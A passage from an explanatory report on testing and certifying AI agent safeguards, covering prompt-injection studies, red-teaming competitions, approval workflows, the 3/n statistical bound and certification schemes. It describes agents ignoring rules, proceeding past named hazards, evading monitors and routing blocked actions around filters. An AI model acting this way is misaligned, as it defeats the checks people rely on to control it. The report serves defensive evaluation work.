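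In a larger run, the prompt forbade messaging other workers, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The rule clearly wasn't enough, but it is harder to say whether it had any effect, because the larger run also included a sentence about scoring that the original incident report lacks. Not mentioning the board worked much better than forbidding messages, and Wang and colleagues advise keeping shared services out of such environments.

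Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tried to compare a written rules file with a gate, a program that blocks forbidden requests before they reach a service. Three coding agents were given chances to break the rules, such as a leftover password and a destructive shortcut. When agents had neither the rules file nor the gate, a forbidden request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. With the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary 5 times in 90 steps, 3 times without the rules file and 2 with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. Because of a mistake in Dhuri's script, agents with the rules file never met these boundaries without the gate, so the experiment can't show whether the file alone would have changed anything.

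The file also lowered one agent's score on Dhuri's hidden tests. One of its rules required agents to protect against processing the same request twice, and another required them to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI followed the first rule when the two conflicted, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents' scores barely changed.

### Checks on tool calls

Wang and colleagues' clearest comparison of such checks involves an add-on tool that changes after the user has approved it. When they tied the approval to the tool's name, the changed tool stayed approved, and harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions. They then tied the approval to a hash of the tool's description, a short fingerprint that is computed from the text and changes when the text does. With the software comparing fingerprints at every call, harm occurred in 0 of 16 sessions.

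A company could truthfully tick "we approve every tool" with either arrangement. To distinguish them, the item would need to read "a tool loses its approval when its description changes". Even then, a tool would keep its approval if the vendor changed what it does but not its description.

Many other checks failed when the same act took a different form. One blocked web addresses that a site had listed as off limits to automated visitors. In the adaptive variant, the same data was at an address not on that list, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in 3 of 3 sessions. Another check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, but not their attachments. The harm rate in these variants was 28%, within the 18% to 33% range for all rebuilds without a safeguard. The two figures cover different incidents, so the checks may still have helped, but a company shouldn't rely on a check that detects only one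 form of an action.

These failures can happen without an attacker. An address may be unlisted because the site's owner forgot it, so the results for adaptive variants are relevant to accidents too.

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents with their built-in safeguards switched on and off. They ran 2,500 trials on tasks whose files, tools or web pages contained an attack. Separate programs checked how much of the real task the agent completed and how much of the attack succeeded.

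| Safeguard switched on | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57% → 1% | 91% → 66% |
| Read-only mode | 8% → 1% | 70% → 36% |
| List of blocked commands | 42% → 1% | 95% → 100% |
| List of allowed commands | 98% → 50% | 99% → 98% |
| Limits on file locations | 95% → 47% | 82% → 82% |
| Limits on outside tools | 82% → 54% | 73% → 74% |
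| Filter for injected instructions | 27% → 23% | 85% → 83% |

Each row uses different tasks and attacks, so these figures can't be used to rank the safeguards either. They do show how much legitimate work isolation can prevent. One task required the agent to install packages from the internet, and a malicious package sent data out during the installation. Cutting off the network stopped both the leak and the legitimate download. Allowing connections only to approved destinations might have stopped the leak while preserving more of the work, provided the attacker's server wasn't on the list.

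The list of blocked commands looks surprisingly good compared with Wang and colleagues' adaptive variants, probably because the attacks were fixed in advance and used commands on the list. The list of allowed commands had an obvious gap. In one trial it rejected a malicious script, but the agent then ran the same script through Python, an approved program. IBM's testers had got past a command filter in much the same way.

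The averages also don't show how much results varied between products. Limits on file locations cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI but made no difference in Claude Code, where it stayed at 97.5%. All six products ran on the same language model, so the difference comes from the products. But the study used only one model and included an attack in every task, so it can't show how the safeguards would perform with other models or against ordinary mistakes.

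### Tracking where data came from

Data-flow tracking, which Debenedetti and colleagues' design also uses, could let an invoice agent read a vendor's bank details to make a payment but stop it from emailing them to a stranger. Wang and colleagues saw no harm in 141 sessions with this safeguard, but saw harm in 3 of 62 sessions with the adaptive variants. At least one model, GPT-5.6-luna, still finished most of its tasks (18 of 27) with the safeguard in place.

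This is the strongest result in their comparison because it held up fairly well when the team tried to bypass the safeguards. But the category also includes combinations of several safeguards, so tracking may not account for all of the result. Tracking also wouldn't stop the unwanted subscription renewal, in which the agent sent approved payment details to an approved vendor.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a monitor of this kind. In one case, an agent may send an outside auditor only invoice totals, but a hidden instruction leads it to copy the full invoice rows into a file and ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so a check on that call alone finds nothing wrong. The monitor tracks what went into the file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and using it to block actions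 reduced completed violations from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

### Confirmation by a person

Confirmation also prevented all harm in the rebuilds, but it came from a simulated user that approved only actions requested in the task, and real people are much less reliable.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action approved 96 of the 238 excessive ones (40%). Some may have wanted what they approved, such as the lounge pass, but 12 of the 34 also let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

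Writing rules in advance didn't help. Another group could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. Late in the study, Yan recruited extra people for this group only, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the approval rates.

What the approver sees makes a considerable difference. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on safe and unsafe requests:

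| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but the difference from the full log is small enough to be due to chance. Nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests still got through with the best screen.

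On these figures, a person would stop roughly 45% to 76% of the unsafe requests that reach them. The share could be higher for finance staff who know their vendors. It could be lower because more than a third of the requests in both studies were unsafe, and people probably pay less attention when nearly every request is safe.

Many users stop reviewing their agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents misusing files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. Without automatic approval, a user can face hundreds of prompts in a session. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of automatic approval, using another model as the reviewer. Removing the review raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%, but the agents also completed more of their real work, with task checks passed rising from 77.1% to 95.4%.

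Wang and colleagues also warn about unfinished work, but their evidence is mixed. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks when it needed confirmation, against 94 of 234 without any safeguard. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without, and Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 120 of 234 to 21 of 27. The tasks differed between the two conditions, so these results don't isolate the effect of confirmation on completion. GPT-5.6-luna probably left tasks unfinished because it stopped and waited, or because the simulated user refused a step the work required.

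### Warnings that name the hazard

Most of the harmful steps that Wang and colleagues could explain happened either because the task called for them or because nothing had shown the agent the danger. They therefore tried adding a note after every tool output. For each model, they used only the 7 to 11 rebuilt incidents in which that model had done harm most consistently, so harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions without a note.

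| Change | Harmful sessions, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
| User repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| Note gives the fact only | 58% to 82% |
| Note gives the fact and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |

In the Replit case, the full warning was that the tests drop the production database. With full warnings like this one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 1 of 40 sessions. The results with the neutral note show that not just any interruption would have made the models more careful. Harm also fell, to between 17% and 60%, when the task itself mentioned a safe way to do the job. It stayed at 67% or more when a safe way existed but the task didn't mention it.

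Warnings are limited because somebody has to know about a hazard to write one. A developer who realises that the tests will wipe the live database should separate the databases, which removes the danger for every model. Warnings make more sense for hazards that the company can't remove. Some people need to renew contracts, so the document-signing service could tell the invoice agent that a renewal creates a new contract. The payment system should still enforce the limit, since some models act despite warnings. In 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the hazard just before acting and went ahead anyway.

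### From one safeguard to a whole checklist

Wang and colleagues chose each safeguard after they knew what had gone wrong. That is reasonable for measuring whether a well-matched safeguard works, which is the "effect" term in the formula for prevented incidents. But a company completing a checklist before launch doesn't know which incident is coming. It might answer the least-privilege item by restricting which files the agent can read, and then have an incident involving a payment in the wrong currency. The harm rates in the rebuilds are therefore probably lower than a company would get from the same kinds of safeguard.

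The paper is also a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and nearly all the sessions used one simple harness that the team wrote. The check with Codex CLI and Claude Code covered ten rebuilds and gave similar totals for the same models. This is reassuring, but the check covered only destructive actions.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested a complete checklist. Several imperfect safeguards could stop more harm together than any one alone, provided they fail in different situations. If a payment check misses 28% of bad payments and an accountant independently misses 40% of those, about 11% get through. But a false invoice that gets past the check may well fool the accountant too.

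Safeguards can also undo each other. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) put a coding agent in a sandbox without network access, which stopped the attacks they tried but also prevented the agent from uploading its reports. They then added a service outside the sandbox that delivered requests to approved destinations. This restored the uploads, but the service checked only where a request was going, not what it contained, so it also delivered secrets that a hidden instruction had told the agent to include. The experiments were small and used one model, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures. A reviewer could have correctly confirmed that the agent had a sandbox and a list of approved destinations, even though it could still leak secrets.

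## What a test passed before launch shows, and how long it holds

Most of the checklists require someone to attack the agent before launch. Suppose a company tests its invoice agent on 300 invoices containing hidden instructions, and the agent follows none of the instructions. The company can truthfully record a pass, but the pass shows less than most people would expect, and it applies only to the agent as it was that day.

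### What 300 clean tests rule out

Assume that every attack has the same chance p of succeeding and that no attempt affects another. The chance of seeing no successes in n attacks is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a value of p is too high to be believable if it would give a result this good less than 5% of the time. The highest believable value solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

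If an agent passes n attack tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean tests, the bound is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests can't rule out one failure in every 100 attacks.

An attacker can usually try more than once. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

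1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% attack success rate in Anthropic's tests against an adaptive attacker, and describes it as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". At 1% per attempt, someone who sends 100 doctored invoices has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

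| Clean tests | Highest believable rate per attempt | Same, over 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Getting the last figure below 5% takes about 6,000 clean tests. A company could run that many tests automatically, but it would struggle to write 6,000 attacks that differ in any useful way.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary mistakes. If the agent pays the wrong amount on 1% of invoices, a batch of 100 will probably contain at least one error. Mistakes are easier to test for than attacks, though, because the company can draw old invoices at random and expect next month's to look similar. Attackers choose their methods deliberately and may use one the testers didn't think of, so the 3/n bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, however many tests the agent passes.

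### When attempts are not independent

The company could also reach 300 tests by running the same 10 doctored invoices 30 times each. That would show whether the agent handles those 10 consistently. As a sample of what attackers might send, it is closer to 10 tests than to 300, and the upper bound for 10 clean tests is about 26%. (The 3/n shortcut runs slightly high for so few.)

Failures also cluster in particular situations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in only 13. In a similar test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all of them in one of 14 scenarios.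 If the attempts were spread evenly, the success rate in that scenario was about 7.6%, so the average understates the risk for a company that uses its agent in a similar situation.

Because of clustering, repeated attempts help an attacker less than the formula predicts, but they still help a lot. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

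Adding tests doesn't help if they all share a flaw. For example, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and 300 such tests would then be no better than 30. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this problem, evaluation awareness, among the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether the model stays within its instructions and authorised scope. The card also warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

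### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A company can meet the checklist item on adversarial testing with either a fixed test or an adaptive one. A fixed test uses attacks created before anyone has studied the agent, while in an adaptive test the attackers revise their attacks based on how the agent responds.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had done well against a public set of attacks called AgentDojo, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tried them on other tasks that they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.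 The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments that they weren't designed for.

CAISI also broke down the results for five harmful tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25. The average covers both sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program, which was among the tasks with high success rates. A launch form that records only one overall percentage would leave out that detail.

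*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a later and much larger test, a month-long public competition held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3%) succeeded, and every model broke its rules in every kind of scenario. The organisers then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a fixed benchmark and ran it on 19 models. A single attempt broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and most models failed nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. Those rates would be lower with ordinary attacks, since every attack in the benchmark had already worked on at least one model.

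Attacks that worked on one model in the competition often worked on others, especially models from the same developer. So running two agents on different models doesn't make one an independent check on the other's payments, particularly if the same developer made both models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model was again successfully attacked. Successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants did not appear to be running out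 of attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to an attacker with a single turn. Their participants had unusual advantages because they could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rate averages beginners with experts, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert's own rate could be well above the average. Real attackers may also get more than one turn. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo got past the rules of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 4.3% of baseline tests and 78.5% of tests with several turns. Those attacks came from the user rather than from text hidden in a document, so the figures may not apply to an invoice agent.

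CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A company that uses a cheaper model and can't hire expert attackers should therefore look for tests built from attacks on the most robust models.

Fixed tests also become less informative over time. By mid-2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting the benchmark from the 2025 competition because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its older injection tests for the same reason. A company that still used any of these tests would pass almost any recent model from the two developers and learn very little from the result.

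### Where the rates stand in 2026

The developers' latest figures are much lower than those from 2025.

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed set of 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% with one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Gray Swan's fixed set of 1,130 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% with one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |
| Automated attacker, coding | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios |
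| Automated attacker, coding | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| OpenAI's automated attacker | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% of attempts |
| OpenAI's automated attacker | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% of attempts |

Anthropic ran the tests in the first four rows and OpenAI those in the last two. In both companies' tests, the attack success rate fell more than tenfold from an older model to a newer one. This is real progress and probably makes casual attacks unprofitable. But at a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

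A determined attacker would probably achieve higher success rates. Anthropic's coding attacker learned on earlier models and then faced Opus 5, so it had no chance to study the new model's weaknesses. That kind of study raised CAISI's figure from 11% to 81%. Anthropic had previously also paid outsiders to attack its newest model directly, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the card. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red to measure the result, which may not show how well Astra resists attacks unlike those it trained on.

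Two tests can rank the same models in opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, 2.94% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna and 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's set, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 43.9% for Luna and 20.0% for Sol. A company choosing between the two models based on one published number could easily pick the wrong one.

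Browser agents have the best result so far. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, the same attacker could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, so "may have solved" is too strong. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

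TechRepublic points out that none of these figures is a particular company's chance of a breach. That chance also depends on how many people attack the agent and what the agent can do if an attack succeeds. The developers tested their models with their own prompts and tools, which differ from the invoice agent's.

### What changes after launch

A pass applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions that was tested. Any of these can change without anyone deciding to launch a new agent.

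Changing a setting can matter as much as replacing the model. When Anthropic switched off Claude Opus 4.8's extended reasoning in the coding test, the attack success rate rose from 7.03% to 17.44%, and the attacker got through in 38 of the 40 scenarios instead of 23. A company might switch it off to save money without treating this as a security decision. OpenAI's reasons for a new review don't include a change of model, and they wouldn't cover this change of setting either. Vendors also revise models without renaming them. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

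A company can pin the model, which means using one exact version until someone approves the next. This keeps a test result valid for longer, but it also keeps the old version's weaknesses. A company that stayed on Opus 4.8 to protect its test results would have missed the improvement in Opus 5. The sensible policy is probably to pin the version, run the tests on each new version, and switch when one does better.

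Pinning works less well for tools, even when developers fingerprint the tools' descriptions and block new functions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that tools and agents can load new packages while they run. A list of versions made at launch would not include those packages.

An agent's access can become dangerous even when nobody widens it. In one of the agencies' examples, a customer support agent keeps the broad permissions it received at start-up. An attacker compromises the agent's scheduling add-on, uses those permissions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack would not have triggered a re-review, because the agent's recorded permissions had not changed. Checking permissions at every request would have helped.

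When a company does widen an agent's access, OpenAI prefers grants with a time limit. If the invoice agent needs to add vendors while the purchasing manager is on holiday, the permission should expire when she returns. Otherwise someone has to remember to remove it, and the next reviewer may treat it as normal.

An agent's memory can change with every task. Testers usually test the agent with an empty memory or one they filled themselves, but after launch it may accumulate hundreds of notes from vendors' emails, including some false ones. No single note is a big enough change to trigger a review. The company could clear the memory after each batch of tasks, or regularly repeat the tests on a copy of the agent with its current memory.

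Attacks also improve, even if the agent stays the same. CAISI's 11% and 81% results are for the same model. Reviews triggered by changes to the agent miss this, so the company also needs to repeat its tests on a schedule, with new attacks. The agencies' advice to evaluate agents continuously and keep updating the threat model covers this better than OpenAI's seven items do.

How long a result lasts also depends on what the company tested. If the payment system refuses any account number that isn't in the vendor database, it will do so whichever model sends the request, and the result holds until someone changes the payment system or its rules. A finding that the model ignored 300 hidden instructions holds only until the model changes. Companies with little time for retesting should therefore put as much of the protection as they can into the payment system, where they need to repeat tests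 less often.

### Whether checks at runtime could replace the launch gate

Since launch tests go out of date, a company could skip them and instead check each action as the agent takes it. A runtime check applies to the current model, tools and permissions, and it deals with the attacks that people actually send instead of the ones that testers imagined. Anthropic's figures give this approach some support. When Anthropic added probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, the attack success rate against Opus 5 in the coding test fell from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the attacker got through in 4 scenarios instead of 13.

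But runtime checks also need testing, and a change of model can weaken them. The same probes barely helped Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Its rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11, presumably by chance. A change of model can also weaken monitors that read the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to attempt sabotage. A company that switched from Sol to Astra would therefore have a weaker monitor, even if it left the monitor unchanged. The switch may still be worthwhile, because OpenAI also found that Astra breaks security restrictions less often overall.

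The main argument for keeping a pre-launch gate is that some harm is permanent. For example, a payment may be unrecoverable by the time anyone reads the alert. OpenAI makes a related point that when an agent reads customer records and drafts emails, requiring approval before it sends anything doesn't change the fact that it has read the records, and the data may still leave by another permitted route.

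A runtime check that blocks an action differs from one that raises an alarm, because a blocked payment needs no recovery. However, someone has to confirm that the block exists and covers every route to the money before the agent makes its first payment. OpenAI had a working monitor before the Hugging Face incident but was not running it on the agents that escaped. A launch gate is therefore still necessary with runtime checks, but reviewers should spend less effort on whether the model resists a list of attacks and more on the worst thing the agent can do before something independent stops it.

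The gate should be stricter when the company can't reverse the harm an agent might do. An agent that drafts summaries for an accountant could start after a short review, with most of the checking done while it works. For payments, the company could let the agent prepare the first 1,000 and have a person release each one. If none is wrong, the upper bound on the rate of ordinary mistakes is about 0.3%, based on real invoices. That estimate depends on the person catching errors, which people approving agents' requests often fail to do. The company would also learn little about attackers who hadn't yet noticed the agent. The agencies advise using continuing evaluation to reduce an agent's autonomy as well as to extend it, so the company should decide beforehand which results would put a person back in charge of releasing payments.

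## Whether a "yes" on the form means the safeguard works

A "yes" on a launch form can rest on anything from an engineer's word to a record of every action the agent has taken. The evidence comes in roughly four grades. The weakest is attestation, the company's own word. In a document audit, someone outside the team reads the policies, settings and records behind that statement. In a technical test, someone tries to make the safeguard fail. Continuous evidence is a record, made while the agent works, of whether the safeguard operated each time the agent needed it. (Accountants also use "attestation" for an outside auditor's report, so a vendor's "SOC 2 attestation" is closer to a document audit.)

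### One item, four truthful answers

Suppose a checklist item requires a person to approve every payment. The invoice agent requests 400 payments a day, and an accountant approves each one in about three seconds without opening the invoice. Reviewers at each grade might find the following.

| Grade of proof | What the reviewer finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The finance manager confirms that company policy requires approval | Yes |
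| Document audit | The policy exists, and 25 sampled payments all carry the accountant's name and a time | Yes |
| Technical test | The payment system refuses a payment that nobody has approved | Yes |
| Continuous evidence | The log shows an approval before each of last month's 8,000 payments | Yes |

All four answers are true, but a false invoice would still get through. The better grades do rule out some problems. The technical test shows that the agent can't pay anyone while the accountant is on holiday, and the log shows that nobody switched off the approval step after launch. But the company is relying on the accountant to judge whether each invoice is genuine, and every reviewer checked only that she clicked to approve it.

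Someone could spot the problem by checking the times in the log. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers using the most effective screen took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, 400 payments would take the accountant nearly four hours a day, rather than the current 20 minutes.

*Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells companies to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to log each AI decision a reviewer overrides, with the reason. Both steps would help here, but if the accountant rejected none of the 8,000 payments, the empty log wouldn't show whether the agent made no mistakes or she missed them.

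A company can test its approval step by planting false payment requests, such as an invoice with a changed account number, and counting how many the employee who approves payments stops. If she stops 30 out of 30, the 3/n rule puts her highest plausible miss rate at 10% for errors of that kind. If she approves 12 of the 30, the approval step catches about 60% of such payments, which is much more useful to know than a "yes" on the form. The planted requests have to be rare and unannounced, or she will look more carefully than usual, and the payment system has to cancel any that she approves.

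Some checklist items are easier to verify than others. A document audit is enough to confirm that the agent has an owner, and a technical test can show that it cannot change bank details. Safeguards that depend on people's attention need repeated tests with planted errors, because attention fades.

### How certification schemes check an agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a certification specifically for AI agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An outside auditor collects evidence and writes the report. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and repeats them every quarter between annual audits.

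The scheme therefore combines a document audit with a technical test. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the audit, which covers a company's governance, policies, processes and operational safeguards. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, includes unauthorised tool calls in the testing. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists outside tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months. But Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society areas, so the evidence isn't equally strong for every requirement.

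Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. By the 3/n rule, 5,000 tests would put the highest plausible failure rate at about 0.06%, but only if the agent passed them all and the simulations really differ from one another. A buyer would need to know how many tests the agent failed, and in which scenarios.

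Quarterly testing is better than a single test at launch, but if a vendor changes its model a week after a test, nearly three months could pass before the next one. AIUC also reviews its requirements quarterly and added some for voice agents in January 2026, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Two certificates from the same year may therefore be based on different versions of the requirements.

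A larger weakness is that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". According to Zeltser, the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which agent, tools and data to certify. A vendor could certify an agent that reads invoices and then sell a version that also pays them. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

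Other schemes cover agents less directly. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how a company manages its AI, so a certificate doesn't establish how any particular agent behaves. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, requires human oversight of AI systems. Its assessors look for procedures and then test a sample where possible. One suggested test is to confirm that a human operator can evaluate the model's outputs and intervene in its actions. The company with the inattentive accountant would pass this test because she is able to intervene.

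The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* call for an independent audit at least once a year. Among other things, auditors look for records of penetration tests by independent specialists. Such a record confirms that a test took place, but the auditor still has to read the report to learn whether the agent passed and whether anyone fixed the problems the testers found.

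### Who pays the assessor

The vendor pays for AIUC-1 certification. According to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles startups, AIUC sells certification and insurance together to young AI companies, whose corporate customers want to know whether an agent is safe and who pays if it isn't. The policies cover up to $50 million. AIUC also helps vendors prepare. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a four-to-eight-week process in which AIUC's team looks for gaps and then works with the vendor to close them.

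AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, helps vendors meet the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Vendors choose their own auditor, so auditors also have a reason to be quick and lenient. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

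AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. The strength of this argument depends on who pays the claims. Why You Should Join describes the policies as backed by an insurance carrier, and ElevenLabs, a company that makes voice agents, says "leading insurers" underwrite its cover. If those insurers bear most of the losses, a lenient certificate costs AIUC less. They would presumably stop working with AIUC if the agents it certified kept producing claims, but that could take years.

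AIUC's co-founder Kvist compared its work to car safety testing, telling Fortune (2025), "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." But car insurers built those crash-test standards, whereas AIUC's customers are the companies whose products it tests. Even with this conflict of interest, AIUC's quarterly test is probably better evidence than the vendor's own "yes". A company buying an agent that will make payments should also test the payment limits itself, which takes an afternoon and doesn't depend on the incentives of AIUC or the vendor.

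### Hospitals that bought security technology

Much of the evidence on the gap between compliance and practice comes from US hospitals, which are legally required to protect patient records. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) tried to explain why breaches were becoming more common even as organisations spent more on security. They suspected that some hospitals adopt security measures substantively, building them into daily work, while some adopt them symbolically, to satisfy regulators and others.

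The study covered about 4,000 hospitals in 2005 and nearly 5,900 in 2013. Each year, Angst and colleagues counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection, and noted whether it had a breach. They recorded 938 breaches.

Across all the hospitals, those with more security technology were more likely to have a breach. Angst and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups according to how their risk changed over time. More technology was associated with a risk that grew over the years in the group they call symbolic, while the growth in the group they call substantive was small enough to be due to chance. By 2013, the predicted risk was 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group. Additional technology did not measurably reduce breaches even in the substantive group.

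The data don't fully support these labels, because Angst and colleagues never observed whether a hospital used its technology properly. They inferred symbolic adoption from the pattern of breaches, and then found that the hospitals in that group tended to be older, smaller, for-profit and less innovative with technology. Such hospitals may have had more breaches for other reasons, such as old equipment or too few staff, so the study is weaker evidence than it seems that a safeguard on paper doesn't protect anyone.

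The symbolic group also appears to be small. Only 2.1% of hospitals had a breach in 2013, so if the model's predictions match the actual rate, a group with a risk of at least 38% could include at most about one hospital in 18. The study also counted a breach at a hospital chain once for every hospital in the chain, so a single theft could add dozens of breaches to the total.

To explain why hospitals with more technology had more breaches, Angst and colleagues suggest that hospitals attract hackers when they publicise their new security. They found little sign that breaches had led hospitals to buy more technology. Another possibility is that better-equipped hospitals notice more of their breaches. The paper cites an estimate that only one breach in ten is ever discovered. A company that adds proper logging to its invoice agent could likewise notice more incidents.

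### Hospitals that attested

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied something closer to a launch form. The US government gave healthcare providers financial incentives to make "meaningful use" of electronic health records, and to qualify they had to attest that they met a list of requirements. According to SOAPware's software manual *13. Protect Electronic Health Information*, individual practitioners had to answer "YES" to having conducted or reviewed a security risk analysis, installed updates "as necessary" and corrected the deficiencies they found. A single "YES" therefore covered three tasks, each of which a practitioner could do well or badly.

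Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that had attested to the first stage of the programme with similar hospitals that had not, then compared how breaches changed in the two groups. This helps to rule out lasting differences between hospitals, and trends that affected all of them, as explanations for any difference in how breaches changed.

| Kind of breach | Soon after attesting | Later |
|---|---|---|
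| By outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Accidental, by insiders | More | Fewer |
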